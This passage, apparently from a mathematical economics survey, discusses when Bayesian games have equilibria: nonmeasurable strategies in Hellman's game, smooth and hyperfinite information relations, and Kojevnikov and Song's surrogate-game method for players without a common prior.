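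An ex ante payoff is an integral over states, and a nonmeasurable strategy may leave that integral undefined. In a pure nonmeasurable equilibrium of Hellman's game, the agent at $(1,x)$ plays U for some sequences $x$ and D for the others. Every set of positive probability contains two sequences that differ in exactly one place, and the agents at those two sequences play opposite actions. So every measurable subset of the U-sequences or of the D-sequences has probability zero. The prior therefore gives no basis for assigning U one probability rather than another.

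Each type's expected payoff is still well defined because it depends on only finitely many states, so Simon and Hellman can speak of interim equilibria in nonmeasurable strategies. But if we add an uninformed player who must bet on whether the agent at $n = 1$ plays U, her expected payoff from either bet is undefined. Hellman and Levy use this kind of extra player to turn a game with only nonmeasurable equilibria into one with no equilibrium. Nonmeasurable equilibria also depend on the axiom of choice, so Simon regards their existence as partly a philosophical question.

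Finitely additive probabilities give every game with bounded payoffs an equilibrium in the sense of Khan and colleagues, but they do not remove the problem if they must respect the information structure. *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2022) gives a rule for assigning each point of a probability space a "colour" from a triangle. The permitted colours at a point form a nonempty convex set that depends upper hemicontinuously on the point and on the colours at a few related points. An assignment can obey the rule almost everywhere, but no such assignment is measurable for any finitely additive measure that extends the probability and is invariant under the maps between related points. If the rule did not depend on the point's location, a fixed-point theorem would give a solution with the same colour everywhere.

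### The step of the proof that fails

In Hellman's game, the strategy sets are compact and convex, and the best responses to any measurable strategy form a nonempty convex set. If the best-response correspondence also had a closed graph, the Fan–Glicksberg theorem would give an equilibrium. The game has no equilibrium, so the graph is not closed, and expected payoffs cannot be jointly continuous.

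The firewall strategies show the discontinuity. Before the firewall, the agent at $(n,x)$ plays U if $x_0 x_1 \cdots x_{N-n-1} = 1$ and D otherwise. As $N$ grows, these products involve more signs, and the strategies converge narrowly to a fair coin at every type, as the digit strategies do. In the units of the table, agents well before the firewall average 0.75, but at the limit they average 0.5 and could get 0.6 by always playing U. The possible average gain therefore tends to zero along the sequence but is positive at the limit.

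### Components that can be labelled

A component is a set of states connected through pairs that some player cannot tell apart, such as a chain in Simon's game. The players always have common knowledge of which component contains the true state. Hellman and Levy assume that each type gives positive probability to every state it contains, so each component is countable and has its own equilibrium. The remaining task is to choose these equilibria so that the combined strategies are measurable.

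They call the common knowledge relation smooth if there is a measurable function $\psi$ such that $\psi(x) = \psi(y)$ exactly when $x$ and $y$ are in the same component. Equivalently, some measurable set contains exactly one state from each component. Their theorem has two parts:

- If the relation is smooth, every game with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs has a measurable equilibrium.
- If a relation is not smooth but can arise from finitely many players' information of this kind, some game with that relation and a common prior has no measurable $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for small $\varepsilon$.

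For the first part, they start from the selected state in each component and number the other states measurably. This turns each component into a game with states $1, 2, 3, \dots$, and a measurable rule picks an equilibrium for each game. *Measurable Selection for Purely Atomic Games* (Hellman and Levy, 2019) generalizes the selection argument to also cover some stochastic games. For the second part, they embed Hellman's game in the given relation.

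The lamp game in which both neighbours see the same cost is smooth, because the cost itself is a label. For a less obvious example, adapted from the working version by Hellman and Levy, let the state be a real number $\omega$, and tell player 1 only $|\omega|$ and player 2 only $|\omega + 1|$. Player 1 confuses $\omega$ with $-\omega$, and player 2 confuses it with $-2 - \omega$. Together these reflections generate shifts by 2, so the component of $\omega$ consists of the numbers $\pm\omega + 2k$ for integers $k$. The interval $[0,1]$ contains exactly one number from each component. (The working version has shifts by 1 and the interval $[0, 1/2]$.)

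In Simon's game, by contrast, ergodicity implies that any measurable function that is constant on each chain is constant almost everywhere, so it cannot assign a different value to each chain. If we could measurably select one state from each chain, we could set $\varphi = 0$ at those states and obtain a measurable equilibrium.

Smooth games can have priors without densities, and Hellman and Levy note that expected payoffs in these games are typically discontinuous. Joint continuity is therefore sufficient for existence but not necessary. They also suggest that nonsmooth models are rare in applications, which is a judgment about how economists build models rather than a theorem. Their result does not cover a player who has only some chance of sharing a continuously distributed signal, because her type contains uncountably many states.

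Hellman and Levy (2021), in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*, consider a weaker condition, hyperfiniteness. A relation is hyperfinite if it is the union of an increasing sequence of measurable relations whose components are all finite. For example, call two points on a circle related if some number of turns by a fixed irrational angle takes one to the other. This relation is hyperfinite but not smooth. Hellman and Levy prove that a hyperfinite game with at most countably many states in each type has an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

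If types contain finitely many states, we can see why these games have ex ante approximate equilibria by cutting the components into finite pieces. As the pieces grow, the probability that a type contains states from different pieces tends to zero. If those types play a fixed action, the pieces do not affect one another, so all other types can play an equilibrium within their own piece. Only the types with the fixed action can then gain by deviating. Hellman and Levy conjecture that ex ante approximate equilibria can fail to exist at a higher level of complexity, where the links between states form trees. Simon and Tomkowicz's game does not settle this conjecture, because it does not divide into countable components.

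Restricting what players know about each other's types can also guarantee an equilibrium. *Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic, Levy and Solan, 2026) considers games whose players are ordered so that each knows the types of all the players after her. It proves that every such game has an equilibrium if the action sets are finite, the payoffs are bounded and the type spaces are Polish, which allows types to be real numbers or sequences.

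### Players without a common prior

So far, a common prior has determined which types are negligible and has provided the ex ante payoffs for the fixed-point argument. Kojevnikov and Song do without it. Their players start with beliefs: $\eta_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ is the distribution that type $t_i$ of player $i$ assigns to the other players' types and to any payoff-relevant state that nobody observes. In place of a prior with a density, they assume absolute continuity of beliefs:

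> There is a product probability measure $\nu = \nu_0 \otimes \nu_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \nu_n$ such that, for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$, the belief $\eta_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under $\nu_{-i}$.

Here $\nu_0$ is a distribution of the unobserved state. If the beliefs come from a common prior, this condition implies that the prior has a density. Conversely, if the prior has a density, then under mild measurability assumptions the condition holds after we change beliefs on a negligible set of types.

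As mentioned earlier, their Gaussian beliefs, with mean $r t_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, come from a common prior only if the two variances are equal. The reason is that a common prior would need marginal densities $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ with $f_1(t_2 \mid t_1)\phi_1(t_1) = f_2(t_1 \mid t_2)\phi_2(t_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the belief densities. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $t_1$ and then $t_2$ removes the marginals and leaves

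$$\frac{r}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{r}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

Players with different variances still satisfy absolute continuity of beliefs, with independent standard normal distributions as $\nu$, because a normal density is positive everywhere.

To prove existence, Kojevnikov and Song construct a surrogate game in which $\nu$ is the common prior and types are drawn from it independently. Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(a,t)\,f_i(t)$, where $f_i(t)$ is the density of her belief at $t_i$ with respect to $\nu_{-i}$. Her expected payoff is then the average of her interim payoffs in the original game, weighted by $\nu_i$. The earlier construction also moved correlation from the prior into the payoffs, but here each player has her own density. The players can disagree because each player's beliefs affect only her own payoff. If the original payoffs are bounded and continuous in actions, Balder's theorem gives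 an equilibrium of the surrogate game.

That equilibrium is optimal only for $\nu_i$-almost every type of each player. Kojevnikov and Song require optimality for every type, because without a common prior there is no agreed set of types to ignore. The measure $\nu$ does not settle which types to ignore, because it is a technical device and another choice may have different null sets. For example, if a type $t_i'$ has probability zero under $\nu_i$, we can add a point mass at $t_i'$, and the new measure still satisfies the condition.

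They repair the surrogate equilibrium by replacing each player's action at her exceptional types with a measurably chosen best response. These types have probability zero under $\nu$, so by absolute continuity no type of any other player gives them positive probability. The change therefore doesn't affect any other type's payoff from any action, and every type of every player is now optimizing. This is why the condition on beliefs has to hold for every type, not just almost every type.

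Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of every such surrogate game. So the original game has an equilibrium exactly when at least one surrogate game does. With countably many types, absolute continuity of beliefs holds automatically, because $\nu_i$ can give positive probability to each type.

The method extends to some discontinuous payoffs, but disagreement makes the conditions stricter. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's theorem requires only the sum of the players' payoffs to be upper semicontinuous, so a downward jump in one player's payoff can cancel an upward jump in another's. In the surrogate game, different densities multiply the two payoffs, so the jumps may not cancel. Kojevnikov and Song therefore assume that each player's payoff is upper semicontinuous in actions.

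Friedenberg and Meier give a version of Hellman's game in which absolute continuity of beliefs fails. Each type is certain of one combination of payoff state and opponent's type, and different types are certain of different combinations. A dominating measure would have to give positive probability to uncountably many combinations, which no probability measure can do. They use this game to show that an equilibrium can fail to exist on the universal type space, which contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

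The condition also fails if all players observe the same signal $w$, which can be any number in $[0,1]$, because each value of $w$ again makes a player certain of different things about the others' types. But each $w$ defines a commonly known piece of the game, and we can look for an equilibrium on each piece, as in the lamp game with a shared cost. Levy (2024), in *Bayesian equilibrium*, studies when these local equilibria combine into a global one. According to Kojevnikov and Song's summary of his result, the whole game has an equilibrium if almost every piece has one and the division into pieces is regular enough. The players may have different priors, provided they agree on which events have probability zero.
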